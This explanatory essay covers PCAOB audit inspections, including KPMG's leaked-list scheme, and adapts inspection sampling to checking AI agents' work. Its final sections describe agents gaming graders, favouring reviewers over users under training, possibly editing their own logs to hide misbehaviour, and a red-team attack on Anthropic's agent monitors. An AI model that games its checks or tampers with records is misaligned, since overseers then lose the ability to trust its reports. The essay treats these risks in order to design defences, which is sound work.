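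Auditors also shift their attention to whatever inspectors are examining, which can have unintended effects. One working paper, *Spillover Effects of Auditor Regulation*, found that companies became better at reducing their taxes after their auditor's first year of exposure to inspection. It attributes this to auditors paying more attention to tax because inspectors did, and passing on some of what they learned. That would benefit shareholders at the expense of the tax authorities.

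Inspections may also drive people out of the profession, which would offset some of the gain in quality, because audits seem to suffer when staff leave. Ma, Wan and colleagues (2022), in *Individual Auditor Turnover and Audit Quality*, used the résumés of more than 106,000 Big Four auditors to measure turnover at each office. Offices with higher turnover had more clients that restated their accounts and issued more incorrect ICFR opinions, especially if the people who left were experienced. A study announced by the University at Buffalo (2025) also links turnover to worse audits and to clients leaving. Turnover may not be the whole cause, since a badly run office could both lose staff and do poor audits.

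None of this shows that inspections make auditors quit. William Docimo and Nina Xu address that question directly in a study they presented at the University of Kansas on May 8, 2026, according to the programme of the *2026 Deloitte/KU Auditing Symposium*. Xu's CV (2026) still listed the study as a working paper in June.

### How KPMG obtained the inspection list

A firm can also lower its expected penalty by finding out which audits inspectors will choose. KPMG did this three years in a row, according to the SEC's order *In the Matter of KPMG LLP* (2019). KPMG admitted the facts the order describes.

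The PCAOB found deficiencies in 23 of the 50 KPMG audits it inspected in 2013, or 46%, up from 34% a year earlier. The SEC's accounting staff were highly critical, and KPMG made better inspection results a priority. It hired Brian Sweet, a PCAOB official who had worked on the team inspecting KPMG, as a partner in the national office that oversaw audit quality.

Before Sweet left the PCAOB in April 2015, he copied confidential files to a personal hard drive. They included the list of KPMG audits that the PCAOB planned to inspect that year, the areas it would examine in each, and its criteria for choosing them. At lunch on his first day at KPMG, his colleagues asked him about the inspections. Sweet later testified that David Middendorf, who headed the national office's work on audit quality, told him the next day to remember where his paycheck came from. Within days, Thomas Whittle, the partner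 who dealt with PCAOB inspections, had asked for the list and forwarded it to Middendorf.

The 2015 list came too late for KPMG to change most of the files, since it had already locked the work papers for all but two of the audits. The firm used the list to prepare for the interviews instead. Sweet told some partners why the PCAOB had picked their audits, so they could tailor their answers. KPMG also had a consultant building a model to predict the following year's selections, and Sweet gave the consultant the PCAOB's criteria.

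KPMG got the next list while it could still revise the audit files. Cynthia Holder, a friend of Sweet's, had followed him from the PCAOB to KPMG. Her former colleague Jeffrey Wada was still an inspector at the PCAOB and was angry about missing a promotion. On March 28, 2016, Wada phoned Holder and read out the names of 13 clients whose audits the PCAOB planned to inspect. KPMG had already signed its opinions for these clients, but auditors at the time had 45 days after signing to assemble the final file, and that period had not ended.

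Seven of the 13 were banks in a programme KPMG had set up to improve its auditing of loan losses, which inspectors had often criticised. A bank must estimate how much of its lending it will never get back, and the auditor must test the estimate. Staff from the national office reviewed the seven files again and suggested revisions, and the audit teams decided which to make. To hide the reason, David Britt, a partner who specialised in banks, told the partners on all 35 audits in the programme that the review was routine.

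KPMG's results improved so much that Whittle worried about how the firm would explain worse results if it couldn't get the list again. Inspectors did not criticize the general part of the loan loss estimates, which covers loans in bulk. The PCAOB singled out two of the revised audits as examples of good work it wanted to learn from.

After the scheme came to light, the PCAOB inspected ten other KPMG bank audits as replacements and found deficiencies in how KPMG had audited loan losses in six of them. If advance notice had made no difference, a split as uneven as none of seven and six of ten would occur by chance about one time in 60. The comparison is rough because the replacement banks may have been harder to audit, and the two counts may not cover exactly the same parts of the loan-loss estimate.

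In early 2017 Wada leaked a preliminary list, and then a final list, of audits selected for inspection. The final list had 47 audits. They were still in progress, so KPMG could change the work as well as the record. Middendorf called the information "too good not to use", and the national office assigned extra people to two of the audits. The extra effort might have improved those two. But when a firm has a reliable list, the chance that an audit not on it will be inspected is close to zero, so inspections no longer give the firm a reason to do those audits well.

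The scheme ended because a partner whom Sweet had warned suspected that the firm had confidential information. Whittle had told Sweet to alert certain partners, including her, and to word the warnings carefully. Her concerns reached KPMG's management, which told the PCAOB and began an investigation before anyone could change the relevant files. The PCAOB had not detected the leak through its own procedures in almost two years, and its inspectors had praised the results.

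### The penalties and the overturned convictions

KPMG agreed in June 2019 to pay $50 million and to hire an independent consultant to review its ethics controls, according to the SEC's *KPMG Paying $50 Million Penalty for Illicit Use of PCAOB Data* (2019). The penalty also covered cheating on internal training exams. Auditors at all levels had shared answers, and some had lowered the pass mark by editing a number in the exam's web link. A few passed with fewer than a quarter of their answers correct. Some of the exams covered training that the SEC had ordered after an earlier failed audit.

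Prosecutors charged six people with fraud. Sweet, Whittle, Britt and Holder pleaded guilty, while Middendorf and Wada went to trial. In March 2019 the jury convicted both of one count of conspiracy to commit wire fraud, and convicted Middendorf of three counts of wire fraud and Wada of two, Investment Executive reported. The jury acquitted them of conspiring to defraud the United States.

None of the convictions stood. Wire fraud requires a scheme to obtain money or property, and prosecutors had treated the PCAOB's inspection plans as its property. In 2022 the federal appeals court in New York ruled in another case, *Blaszczak*, that advance information about a regulator's plans was not government property. The government then conceded that its evidence against Middendorf and Wada was insufficient, according to King & Spalding. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York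 asked the appeals court to send the case back so that it could drop the charges (*Remand to District Court*, 2023), and the court agreed.

The four who had pleaded guilty then asked the trial court to throw out their convictions. The court did so for Britt in January 2024 (Bloomberg Law's *Ex-KPMG Partner Gets Wire Fraud Conspiracy Conviction Expunged* (2024)), for Whittle and Sweet in February (Bloomberg Law's *Two More Ex-KPMG Partners’ Convictions Tossed in Cheating Plot* (2024)) and for Holder in March. Holder had already served eight months in prison, according to Bloomberg Law's *One-time PCAOB, KPMG Exec Gets Her Fraud Convictions Thrown Out* (2024). The court based its rulings on the meaning of property and did not dispute that the leak had happened.

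The other penalties were still considerable, as Bloomberg Law's *KPMG Inspection Cheating Case Wraps But Painful Lessons Linger* (2024) describes. All six were barred from practising before the SEC, and most lost or gave up their accounting licences. KPMG's former head of audit, Scott Marcello, agreed to pay $100,000 for failing to stop the scheme. The PCAOB tightened security around its data and set up an internal tip line. KPMG moved its internal inspectors out of the audit practice and now locks electronic work papers within two business days of issuing a report.

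## Inspecting the firm's quality control system

The KPMG partners who used the leaked inspection lists were in charge of the firm's audit quality and its dealings with inspectors. Audit files reveal little about how people in those jobs behave. The PCAOB also has to evaluate a firm's quality control system, meaning how its leaders choose clients, assign and pay partners, and check the work. In 2026 the PCAOB's board members began to disagree publicly about whether this evaluation should become the main part of an inspection.

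### What inspectors examine

Until QC 1000 takes effect on December 15, 2026, a firm's quality control system has to meet an older standard, QC 20, which covers independence and integrity, personnel, the acceptance of clients, the performance of audits, and monitoring. Inspectors choose procedures to suit the firm's size, its risks and what earlier inspections found, according to the PCAOB's description of its 2026 procedures. They therefore don't test all of these subjects at every firm.

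Inspectors may interview the firm's leaders and read its management reports and financial data to judge whether the leaders' actions and messages show a commitment to audit quality. They may also read a sample of partners' personnel files to see whether pay, promotion and discipline reward good auditing rather than marketing, since a firm with an excellent manual can still give its largest bonuses to the partners who win the most clients.

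To review client acceptance, inspectors may pick particular audits and check whether the firm followed its own rules for deciding whether to take or keep the client. They then check whether the audit responded to the risks the firm had identified. They may also review how the firm supervises foreign affiliates that audit its US clients' overseas operations.

Monitoring includes the firm's internal inspections. PCAOB inspectors may compare their results with the internal inspectors' results for the same audit work, which is about the most direct test of whether a firm can find its own failures. They may also review a later audit of a client whose earlier audit was deficient, to see whether the work has improved.

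### From single audits to the system

Inspectors also draw conclusions about the system from the deficiencies they find in individual audits. They consider the type, severity and frequency of the deficiencies, their likely causes, and the firm's methods. When the same kind of control goes untested in several audits, the firm's template or training is a more likely cause than one auditor's mistake.

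Suppose a firm's procedures are sound and each audit has a 1% chance of a particular lapse. If inspectors review 64 audits a year, they would find that lapse three or more times in fewer than 3% of years. If a faulty template raised the chance to 10%, they would do so in 96% of years. Three cases are therefore good evidence of a faulty template, but not conclusive, because inspectors look for many kinds of lapse. With 40 kinds, each with a 1% chance, about one a year would reach three cases by luck, so inspectors also have to read the template itself.

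Counting the audits that share a weakness can reveal a pattern like the one at EY in 2024, when 13 of 64 audits had the same weakness in testing controls, but it hardly works at small firms. If inspectors review three audits, there is a 73% chance that none of them will contain a lapse that affects a tenth of the firm's audits.

### Part II and the 12 months

If inspectors find significant enough defects in a firm's quality control system, the PCAOB describes them in Part II of the inspection report. Under Section 104(g)(2) of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, each criticism stays out of the public version if the firm addresses it "to the Board's satisfaction" within 12 months of the report's date, according to a PCAOB staff publication on remediation. The firm submits evidence of what it has changed. The head of inspections tells the firm what he or she will recommend to the Board, which then decides.

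The process takes years. In an example that the PCAOB's staff prepared in summer 2026, inspectors review audits of 2024 accounts between April and August 2025, and the report is dated March 31, 2026. The firm then has until March 31, 2027 to fix its system. The staff want the Board to decide whether it has done so within four to nine months of that deadline, but past decisions have taken between four months and three years. If the decision took three years, investors would not read about a defect in the 2024 audits until 2030. A firm that disagrees with the decision can also ask the SEC to review it.

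Deloitte was the first of the Big Four to fail. In October 2011 the PCAOB published Part II of its May 2008 report on a 2007 inspection of the firm. The report criticised a culture that tolerated audits based largely on what the client's managers said, with too little critical analysis and objective evidence. Investors had relied on Deloitte's opinions for more than three years before that criticism was made public.

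In the PCAOB's *Looking to the Future*, board member George Botic said this secrecy "unquestionably works" as an incentive for firms to improve. It gives a firm something to lose, which immediate publication would not. But the threat is only as strong as the harm publication does, and clients reacted little to the PCAOB's early public reports. Botic offered no data on this point.

### What the PCAOB accepts as a fix

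A firm can keep the criticism secret without fully fixing the problem. The PCAOB's *Discussion Draft Staff Guidelines for Developing a Satisfactory Remediation Plan* (2026) gives the test as "substantial, good-faith progress toward achieving the relevant quality control objectives". Staff ask whether the firm's change is meaningful, addresses the criticism, is well designed, was put into practice in time, and works or can be expected to work.

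Another staff paper, the PCAOB's *Analysis of Satisfactory and Unsatisfactory Remediation Determinations* (2026), compares fixes from 34 firms, of which 19 were inspected every year and 15 every three years. The successful firms usually combined several measures, such as a new compulsory template, training that ends with a test, and a check before the audit report goes out. They had also worked out why the failure happened. A firm that traces its mistakes to rushed planning, for example, can change its timetable instead of ordering another course, as firms tend to do when they blame a lack of knowledge.

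Some of the unsuccessful fixes had little substance. One firm asserted that all its staff exercised due professional care but supplied no evidence. Another ran a course on engagement quality review, the check of an audit by a second partner before the firm signs, but only two of the seven partners who do those reviews attended. Training alone rarely satisfied the PCAOB when it had made the same criticism before.

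The staff don't give the number of fixes that succeeded or explain how they chose the 34 firms. Their analysis also shows what persuades the PCAOB, which may differ from what improves audits. Later inspection results count only as supporting evidence. A firm with well-designed measures can satisfy the PCAOB despite bad results at the next inspection, but good results don't make up for badly designed measures. This is sensible because a handful of later inspections can go well or badly by luck. But it means a firm can keep a criticism out of public view while inspectors still find the same deficiencies in its audits.

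### QC 1000

The older quality control standards came from the AICPA and predate the PCAOB. The *Notice of Filing of Proposed Rules* for QC 1000 argues that firms have changed a great deal since then, relying more on technology, their international networks and outside providers, and that ideas about managing quality have changed too. QC 1000 requires a firm to set objectives for quality, identify the risks to meeting them, and design responses to those risks. The firm must also evaluate the system every year and report the result to the PCAOB on the new Form QC.

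The PCAOB adopted its quality control standard, QC 1000, in 2024 and then delayed it by a year, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *PCAOB Asks for Stakeholder Feedback on Strategic Priorities*. On September 9, 2026, the board voted to ease the standard's requirements (Cohn, 2026, *PCAOB relaxes QC 1000 quality control standard*). In the same vote, it changed the related forms and the reporting rule, according to the PCAOB's *All Updates and News Releases*. The SEC approved the amendments on November 2, Bramwell reports.

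Regulators normally let a standard run for several years before they revise it. In June, the chair explained why he would not wait. He said some firms had found certain requirements costlier than expected and doubted that they helped audit quality. He argued that it would be wasteful to make firms pay for systems that the PCAOB might later stop requiring. His point about cost is fair, but nobody will observe what the original requirements would have done, so the case for removing them depends mainly on what firms expected.

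### The case for inspecting systems

In *PCAOB Chairman Logothetis Delivers Remarks at USC SEC Financial Reporting Conference* (June 2026), Logothetis argued that inspectors should test a firm's quality control system first and use audit files to check how it operates in practice. The PCAOB now picks a "non-statistical sample" of audits and infers from it how the whole system works, with "relatively limited direct testing of the system itself". He denied that the change would mean abandoning file reviews.

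The best argument for his plan is that one procedure affects many audits. Suppose a firm does 1,000 audits a year and a faulty template leaves a gap in 80 of them. Inspectors who open 64 files at random will find about five of the 80. Repairing those five leaves the gap in the other 75, whereas correcting the template prevents it in all of next year's audits. Inspectors can already trace a deficiency back to a template, but they usually start from a deficient audit. Testing the system directly might reveal the fault before it affects any audits.

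His most persuasive example is Marcum, an audit firm that took on many SPACs, shell companies that raise money to buy a business. The SEC and the PCAOB alleged that the firm grew faster than its capacity, and that supervision, documentation and risk assessment broke down across its audits. A reviewer could have predicted these problems by comparing the firm's workload with its staff, without reading any audit files.

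Logothetis also cites Arthur Andersen, where central leadership had lost control over partners and local offices. But Andersen is an awkward example, because peer reviewers concentrated on the firm's system and gave the firm a clean report.

The audit of Adelphia, a cable company that collapsed in 2002, shows a similar problem. The SEC alleged that the audit firm's system correctly marked the client as high-risk and assigned a special partner to review the audit, but that the review was not an effective check on the outcome. An inspector would have had to read the audit to discover this, which is why Logothetis keeps file reviews in his plan.

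People support the plan for different reasons. The SEC's chief accountant suggested focusing "less on individual engagement teams and the partners". Board member Christina Ho quoted that remark in the PCAOB's *Statement on the Adoption of the 2026 Budget* when she argued about the cost of inspections. The Center for Audit Quality, the firms' association, used its *Comment Letter on PCAOB Strategic Priorities* (2026) to ask for inspections that take account of QC 1000 systems. Firms would presumably welcome fewer findings against named partners, but they could still be right about systems.

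### The case for inspecting audits

Botic supports more attention to quality control, but he worries about what the PCAOB would give up to provide it. He thinks the prospect of having one's own audit inspected may have improved audit quality more than anything else in the programme, and he asked the board to examine that possibility before cutting the number of reviews.

A finding in an audit file threatens the partner who signed the audit, whereas a criticism of the firm's system is directed at the firm, stays secret if the firm makes progress, and may have no consequences for any individual partner. Opening a file only to check a firm-wide control would not replace the lost threat either, because a partner who expects inspectors to look only at the client acceptance form has no new reason to test revenue properly.

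The law lists reviewing audits and evaluating the quality control system as separate duties. Botic also takes this as a sign that Congress wanted the audit reviews for their own sake, not just as evidence about the system.

Botic hints at a further danger when he says that complex systems tend to regress if nobody monitors them. If deterrence weakened, audits would get worse gradually, and the companies' errors would take years to surface. The PCAOB would also have fewer file reviews in which to notice the decline.

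The two men both want both kinds of review, but they disagree about how many audits inspectors should examine without a system-related reason, and how thoroughly.

### Evidence that would decide it

Logothetis's claim is testable. Inspectors could grade each firm's system before opening any audit files, seal the grades, and then review a random sample of audits at each firm to see whether the grades predicted the deficiency rates. Last year's deficiency rates, which are already available, would serve as the baseline. If the grades predict no better than those rates, they add little as a measure, although testing systems could still help firms improve. Six large firms are too few for such a test, but the PCAOB inspected 143 firms in 2025.

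The PCAOB could also use its past Part II decisions to compare firms. If fixing a system improves audits, firms whose fixes it accepted should later have fewer deficiencies than firms whose fixes it rejected. Both groups might improve anyway, because firms tend to attract criticism after an unusually bad year, so the useful figure is the difference between the groups. Even that difference would exist partly because better-run firms are better at both fixing their systems and auditing.

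An experiment could come close to isolating deterrence. The PCAOB could randomly divide partners at the largest firms into two groups, tell one group that its chance of inspection had doubled and the other that it had halved, and then inspect at those rates. It would have to compare the groups using imperfect measures, such as the hours each team worked or the results of the firm's internal inspections. Comparing deficiency rates would require inspecting many audits in the low-chance group, which would make that group's chance of inspection high.

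Fewer inspections at some firms would not settle the question unless the PCAOB chose those firms at random. If it inspects safe firms less, their results may stay good because they were safe to begin with.

### The council and the staff's proposals

The Inspections Modernization Council has 12 unpaid members, who serve in a personal capacity, and most of its work was due by the end of September, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *PCAOB Establishes Inspections Modernization Council* and *Here's Who's Serving on the PCAOB's Inspections Modernization Council* (2026). On August 24 the PCAOB released the papers from the council's summer meetings, and by November 19 it had announced nothing further from the council. PCAOB staff wrote the papers for discussion, and the board has not approved them, but it has adopted a strategic plan for 2026 to 2030. The July draft of the plan (PCAOB, 2026) included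 an objective to focus inspections on quality control systems.

The staff would first assess each firm's risk, using factors such as partner pay, staff turnover, private equity ownership, restatements and past inspection results, to decide how much to test. In their example for firms inspected every year, inspectors would do 10 to 25 random file reviews at a lower-risk firm and 25 to 60 at a higher-risk one. They would also review audits selected for their risk and some others to test key controls, but the PCAOB's slides give no numbers for these. The total for a Big Four firm could therefore be higher or lower than the 64 inspections it had in 2025.

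The random part could be a real improvement, since each of those firms now has only 12 random picks. If none of 60 random audits were deficient, the upper bound on the firm's deficiency rate would be about 5%, compared with 22% for 12 audits. The bound would be 11% with 25 audits and 26% with 10, the bottom of the lower-risk range, which is slightly worse than now.

At lower-risk firms, inspectors could also rely partly on the firm's own tests of its quality control system, repeating some of them. This would save effort where inspection seems least needed, but a firm can appear less risky than it is. KPMG's inspection results improved while it had the PCAOB's lists of audits to be inspected, and under this approach those results would have counted in its favour.

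The staff also propose to replace Parts I.A, I.B and I.C with grades of severity. The worst grade for an audit would be "audit failure", a term the PCAOB had dropped from its reports. It would apply if the firm lacked enough evidence for its opinion and should do more work to support it, or if the firm might not be independent of its client. A deficiency that now appears in Part I.A could fall into a middle grade, "improvement required", if the rest of the evidence made a material error unlikely.

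This would address the complaint that the present rate treats small gaps and failed audits alike. But when grading a deficiency, staff would also consider what the firm's work after the inspection found. Two auditors who skipped the same test could then receive different grades because one client's accounts turned out to be right.

The share of audits graded as failures under the new definition would not be comparable with today's deficiency rate, and would probably be lower for the same audits. Unless the PCAOB graded some audits under both definitions for a few years, readers could not tell how much of a fall in the rate in 2027 or 2028 came from the new definition.

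## Re-examining work completed by AI agents

An AI agent is a model that carries out a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a database, with little supervision. A company that has agents reconcile its invoices or write its software is in much the same position as an audit client. Most of the work may well be right, but the company often can't tell which parts are wrong. It could borrow the PCAOB's method by having an outsider re-examine some completed tasks and count those that lacked enough evidence. This is easier than inspecting audits in that a reviewer can often run the task again. The main added difficulties are that AI reviewers can make the same mistakes as the agents, and that agents can learn to satisfy whoever checks them.

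### Matching the parts

| Inspecting audits | Inspecting agent work |
|---|---|
| Engagement | One completed task |
| Work papers | The log of the agent's actions, and its output |
| "Sufficient appropriate" evidence | A written rule for the evidence each kind of task needs |
| Part I.A deficiency | A task that the agent reported as done without that evidence |
| PCAOB inspector | A reviewer who did not build, sell or run the agent |
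| Comment form | A chance for whoever runs the agent to point to evidence the reviewer missed |

The company has to write the evidence rule itself. Suppose an agent must compare 300 supplier invoices with their purchase orders and report any overpayments. The rule might require the log to show that the agent opened both documents for every invoice, compared prices and quantities, and followed up each mismatch. If the agent opened only 40 of the purchase orders and reported no overpayments, the task is deficient, even if the company had not overpaid anyone. The rule covers the agent's work rather than its answer because a reviewer who doesn't know the right answer can't tell whether the agent's answer is correct.

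METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, drew the PCAOB's distinction between an unsupported conclusion and a wrong one when it reviewed part of a risk report by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. Anthropic argued in the report that its models posed little risk of catastrophe from automated research. METR thought the evidence in the report would not have been enough to support that conclusion, but agreed with it because of other evidence.

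Audit partners work harder because a finding could reduce their pay or block a promotion. An AI agent has neither pay nor promotions to lose, so re-examination does not deter it from poor work, and the benefit has to come from corrections. A correction can affect much more work than it would in an audit firm, because any change to an agent's instructions or tools, including a harmful one, applies to every later task.

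### Running the task again

Unlike PCAOB inspectors, the company that delegated the invoice task has the original documents, so a person or another agent can repeat the comparison. This check, called re-performance, can reveal a wrong answer even when the agent's log looks orderly.

Rerunning an agent's task to check its work is useful only if the company saves the sources as they were when the agent used them, because web pages and prices in a live database change. If the original task included paying suppliers, the second run must take place in a copy of the system, or the company will pay them twice.

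A second run by the same model is also weaker evidence than it appears, because the model can repeat its own errors. Suppose the agent gets 50 of 1,000 tasks wrong. Half of those errors are random slips, and the other half come from a misunderstanding that the model repeats every time, such as treating a discount as a refund. The second run will disagree with the first on the 25 random slips and on about 24 other tasks where only the second run slipped. A person who examines these 49 or so disagreements will find the first run's 25 slips but miss the 25 errors caused by the misunderstanding, because both runs give the same wrong answer. A model from another developer may not make the same mistake. A person working from the original invoices is even less likely to make it, but costs far more.

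Many tasks also have no single right answer. Two agents can write different programs that both work, or different summaries of the same contract, so a difference between their outputs doesn't show that either is deficient. The reviewer of such a task has to judge the work itself, as an inspector does.

### What the log leaves out

Auditors decide what to record in their work papers. An agent's log can be more complete, because ordinary software can record every file the agent opened and every command it ran. If an agent was asked to check 300 purchase orders, for example, a reviewer can quickly check whether it opened all of them.

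The log does not show which of the files an agent opened affected its answer. An agent might open the current price agreement but take the price from an old email in the same folder. Many models write out their reasoning as they work, but that text may not match the process that produced the answer. Whether written reasoning would reveal serious misbehaviour is still under investigation. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) lists this question among the four areas that Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, plans to examine at OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT.

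Questioning an agent afterwards helps a reviewer less than interviewing an audit team, because auditors may remember what they did, while an agent in a new session usually has only the log. The agent's explanation may help the reviewer find a log entry, but it can't replace a missing one.

The log also needs protection, because an agent that can edit its own log could change it before a review, as KPMG revised audit files before inspectors opened them. METR warned in October 2026 that AI systems may cover up evidence of misbehaviour. One of its staff spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own agents and found several new vulnerabilities. The safest log comes from separate software that the agent can't alter. As with an audit file, people may add to the log but not remove anything from it.

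### Code that passed its tests

The best evidence about accepted agent work comes from software, where experts can re-examine programs that have passed automatic tests. METR (2026) based a study on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from open-source projects. For each problem, an agent writes a patch (a proposed change to the code), and an automatic grader tests it.

METR recruited four people who maintain three of these projects. It asked them to decide, much as they would in their normal work, whether to merge each patch (accept it into the project's main code). They reviewed 296 patches by five AI models, including 265 that had passed the grader, and 47 human patches that the projects had accepted years earlier. METR did not tell them who had written each patch.

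According to METR's summary, the maintainers would not merge roughly half of the patches that had passed the grader. More exactly, its averages imply that they would have merged about 40% of those patches, since the models passed the grader on about 58% of the problems and the maintainers would have merged patches for only about 23%.

However, the maintainers also rejected 32% of the human patches, all of which their projects had already accepted. METR therefore divided each merge rate by 68%. This is the same as the Rogan–Gladen correction with a specificity of 68% and a sensitivity of 100%, and it assumes that the maintainers reject every bad patch and about a third of the good ones. After the correction, about 58% of the patches that passed the grader deserved merging and 42% did not.

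The correction depends on only 47 human patches. The maintainers' acceptance rate for good patches could plausibly be from 54% to 80%, so the share of passing patches that did not deserve merging could be from about 27% to 51%. METR's published margins of error don't include this uncertainty. If the maintainers also accepted some bad patches, the true share would be higher.

The maintainers mainly rejected patches that didn't fix the problem, that broke other code, or that worked but were badly written or ignored the project's conventions. Failures of the last kind are closer to the deficiencies in Part I.B than to those in Part I.A, and a company that cares only whether its software works would count fewer failures. But even when METR passed every patch that the maintainer thought was at least 80% of the way to being acceptable, the models' scores were only about half of what the grader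 gave them.

METR's figures do not describe current agents, because the newest model in the study came out in September 2025 and agents have improved a great deal since. Each agent also had only one attempt, while a human programmer would normally revise a patch after a reviewer's comments. The problems were small, and the human solutions changed about 17 lines on average.

A company can reuse the design with its own agents. It would hide who did each piece of work and mix in human work it had already accepted, to measure how often its reviewers reject good work.

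Automatic tests can also reject good work. OpenAI points out that programmers write a project's tests to check one particular change, so the tests may reject another valid solution. In METR's sample, the maintainers looked at failed patches for 27 problems and found only one problem where the grader had rejected a valid solution.

### AI models as reviewers

Experts are too expensive to review thousands of tasks, so companies will be tempted to have AI models do it. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests how well models can judge work that has no answer key. A model wrote proposals for AI safety research, and experienced researchers scored them from 1 to 5, first alone and then after discussing their disagreements in pairs. The test consists of 92 pairs of proposals where the researchers were confident and the scores differed by at least two points. For each pair, the model being tested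 has to choose the proposal that the researchers preferred.

The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, chose correctly 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and an estimated 77% for an experienced researcher. With only 92 pairs, each model's result has a margin of error of about 10 points, so even Fable 5's score could be due to chance. Almost all of the models scored within two standard deviations of chance.

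Fable 5 did better, at 69%, on the 74 pairs in which the two proposals answered different questions. Judging research proposals is harder than checking invoices, but some delegated work, such as market research or legal strategy, is more like a research proposal. Suppose a reviewer of such work correctly judges 60% of sound tasks and 60% of deficient ones. Its sensitivity and specificity add up to 1.2, and correcting for its mistakes makes the margin of error five times as wide. Reviewing 200 tasks would then give about as much information as reviewing eight with a perfect reviewer.

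The human researchers also disagreed a good deal. Their estimated agreement was 53% before the discussions. Afterward, it rose to 68% for the judgments that researchers felt strongly about, and to 77% once Baig and colleagues kept only the pairs with clearly different scores. Some disagreements arose only because someone had misread a proposal. A conversation before a finding becomes final, like the one that surrounds a comment form, could remove such mistakes.

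AI reviewers may also fail on the same tasks as the agent or as each other. If two reviewers each catch 70% of deficient tasks and their misses are unrelated, together they catch 91%. If they miss the same tasks, they still catch only 70%, and comparing their results would not reveal that they had missed any.

A better check is to plant known errors. The company could take 100 tasks that experts have judged sound, introduce a realistic mistake into half of them, and mix all 100 into the reviewer's normal work. This measures both sensitivity and specificity, though planted mistakes may be easier to find than natural ones.

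### Training on the findings

Auditors shift their attention to whatever inspectors examine, and training can have a similar but more direct effect on an AI agent. In reinforcement learning, a developer scores a model's attempts at a task and adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. If the score comes from a reviewer, training rewards whatever the reviewer approves, whether or not the work is good. Apollo Research says its work with OpenAI has shown that models can increasingly favour the grader's preferences over the user's instructions as this training progresses. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) raises a similar problem with developers' safety tests, since it is hard to tell whether training has simply taught the models to game them.

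Most companies don't train the models they use, but they can still cause a milder version of the problem by adding each finding to the agent's instructions. An agent told to show that it opened every purchase order will open them all, perhaps without comparing the prices. The deficiency rate would then fall even though the work hadn't improved.

To keep the rate meaningful, a company could set aside a random sample of each period's reviews for measurement only. It would withhold those findings from anyone who trains or instructs the agent until it had calculated the rate. Some failures would continue for longer as a result, so the company would have to make an exception for dangerous ones. It could also change what reviewers look at from time to time, as the PCAOB does with its less common audit areas.

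### A plan for 10,000 tasks

Suppose a company's agents complete 10,000 tasks in a quarter. The company flags 1,000 of them as risky, for example because they moved large sums or their logs show repeated errors. Reviewers examine random samples of 150 flagged tasks and 50 unflagged tasks. They find 45 of the flagged tasks and 2 of the unflagged tasks deficient.

| Group | Tasks | Reviewed | Found deficient | Observed rate | Corrected rate |
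|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,000 | 150 | 45 | 30% | 40% |
| Other | 9,000 | 50 | 2 | 4% | 1.5% |

The raw deficiency rate is 47 out of 200, or 23.5%. Weighting each group by its share of all tasks, to allow for the extra reviews of risky ones, gives

0.1 × 30% + 0.9 × 4% = 6.6%

Suppose also that the reviewers catch 70% of deficient tasks (a sensitivity of 0.70) and pass 97% of sound ones (a specificity of 0.97). The corrected rate is

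(0.066 + 0.97 − 1) / (0.70 + 0.97 − 1) = 0.036 / 0.67 ≈ 5.4%

So about 537 of the 10,000 tasks would be deficient. If the same reviewers examined all 10,000, they would find 376 of the deficient tasks and miss the other 161. They would also wrongly fail 284 sound tasks, so 43% of their 660 findings would be wrong.

Nearly all the false alarms come from the ordinary tasks. About 18 of the 300 findings on flagged tasks would be false, because many of those tasks are truly deficient. Among ordinary tasks, about 266 of the 360 findings would be false. A manager who treats every finding as proof of bad work would therefore usually be right about flagged tasks, but would be wrong about most of the ordinary tasks that had findings.

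The 5.4% is also very uncertain, because it depends heavily on 2 findings in 50. The estimate would have been 2.7% with one finding and 8.1% with three. Even if none of the ordinary tasks were deficient, reviewers who wrongly fail 3% of sound work would report at least two findings 44% of the time.

The 95% confidence interval for 2 in 50 runs from about 0.5% to 14%. After correction, the share of deficient tasks in the ordinary group could be from zero to 16%. The overall rate could therefore be from about 4% to 18%, or 400 to 1,800 tasks. This calculation treats the flagged group's rate and the reviewers' accuracy as exactly known, so the real uncertainty is wider.

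A small error in the assumed specificity would also change the corrected rate, which would be 3.9% at a specificity of 96% and 6.8% at 98%. To measure the specificity to within one percentage point, the company would need reviews of about 1,100 tasks known to be sound, more than five times as many as in the plan. Reviewers as strict as METR's maintainers would make the plan useless, because with a specificity of 68% they would report findings in far more than 6.6% of tasks even if every task were sound.

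Having a second reviewer re-examine only the 47 tasks that failed would take less work. The company would count a task as deficient only if the second reviewer also failed it. If that reviewer is equally accurate and makes unrelated mistakes, the share of sound tasks that fail both reviews is about 0.1%, down from 3% with one review. Sensitivity also drops, from 70% to 49%, and the correction has to allow for that, but false alarms would make up only about 3% of findings. Two copies of the same model would not give this benefit, because their mistakes would be related.

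As with audits, reviewing more ordinary tasks and fewer flagged ones would give a more precise deficiency rate but find fewer deficient tasks. If reviewers checked 41 flagged tasks and 159 ordinary ones, the standard error of the weighted rate would fall from 2.5 percentage points to 1.6, but they would expect to find about 19 deficient tasks instead of 47.

The result applies to the agents that did the work. If the company switches to a new model halfway through the quarter, it should estimate a separate rate for each model's tasks. Reviews of the old model's tasks may not predict the new model's rate well, even though the company would normally expect the new model to be better.

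### Proposals for auditing AI developers

A company can run this plan itself, but it might choose a lenient reviewer, as audit firms could under peer review. The seller of the agents has even less reason to want a strict reviewer. So far, the main proposals for outside inspection cover AI developers and the safety of their models, and would not check the tasks that customers delegate.

Brundage (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, argues that outsiders cannot reliably judge whether leading AI developers' safety and security claims are accurate. In several respects, AI gets less rigorous outside scrutiny than company accounts do. Brundage, a former OpenAI adviser, runs the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit that wants independent auditors for these developers. In a podcast interview (Rozenshtein and Brundage, 2026, *Scaling Laws*), he discussed AVERI's case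 for auditing the organisation that builds the models instead of individual models. Auditors would then have to decide how far checking an organisation's procedures can replace inspecting its work, a question on which Logothetis and Botic disagree at the PCAOB.

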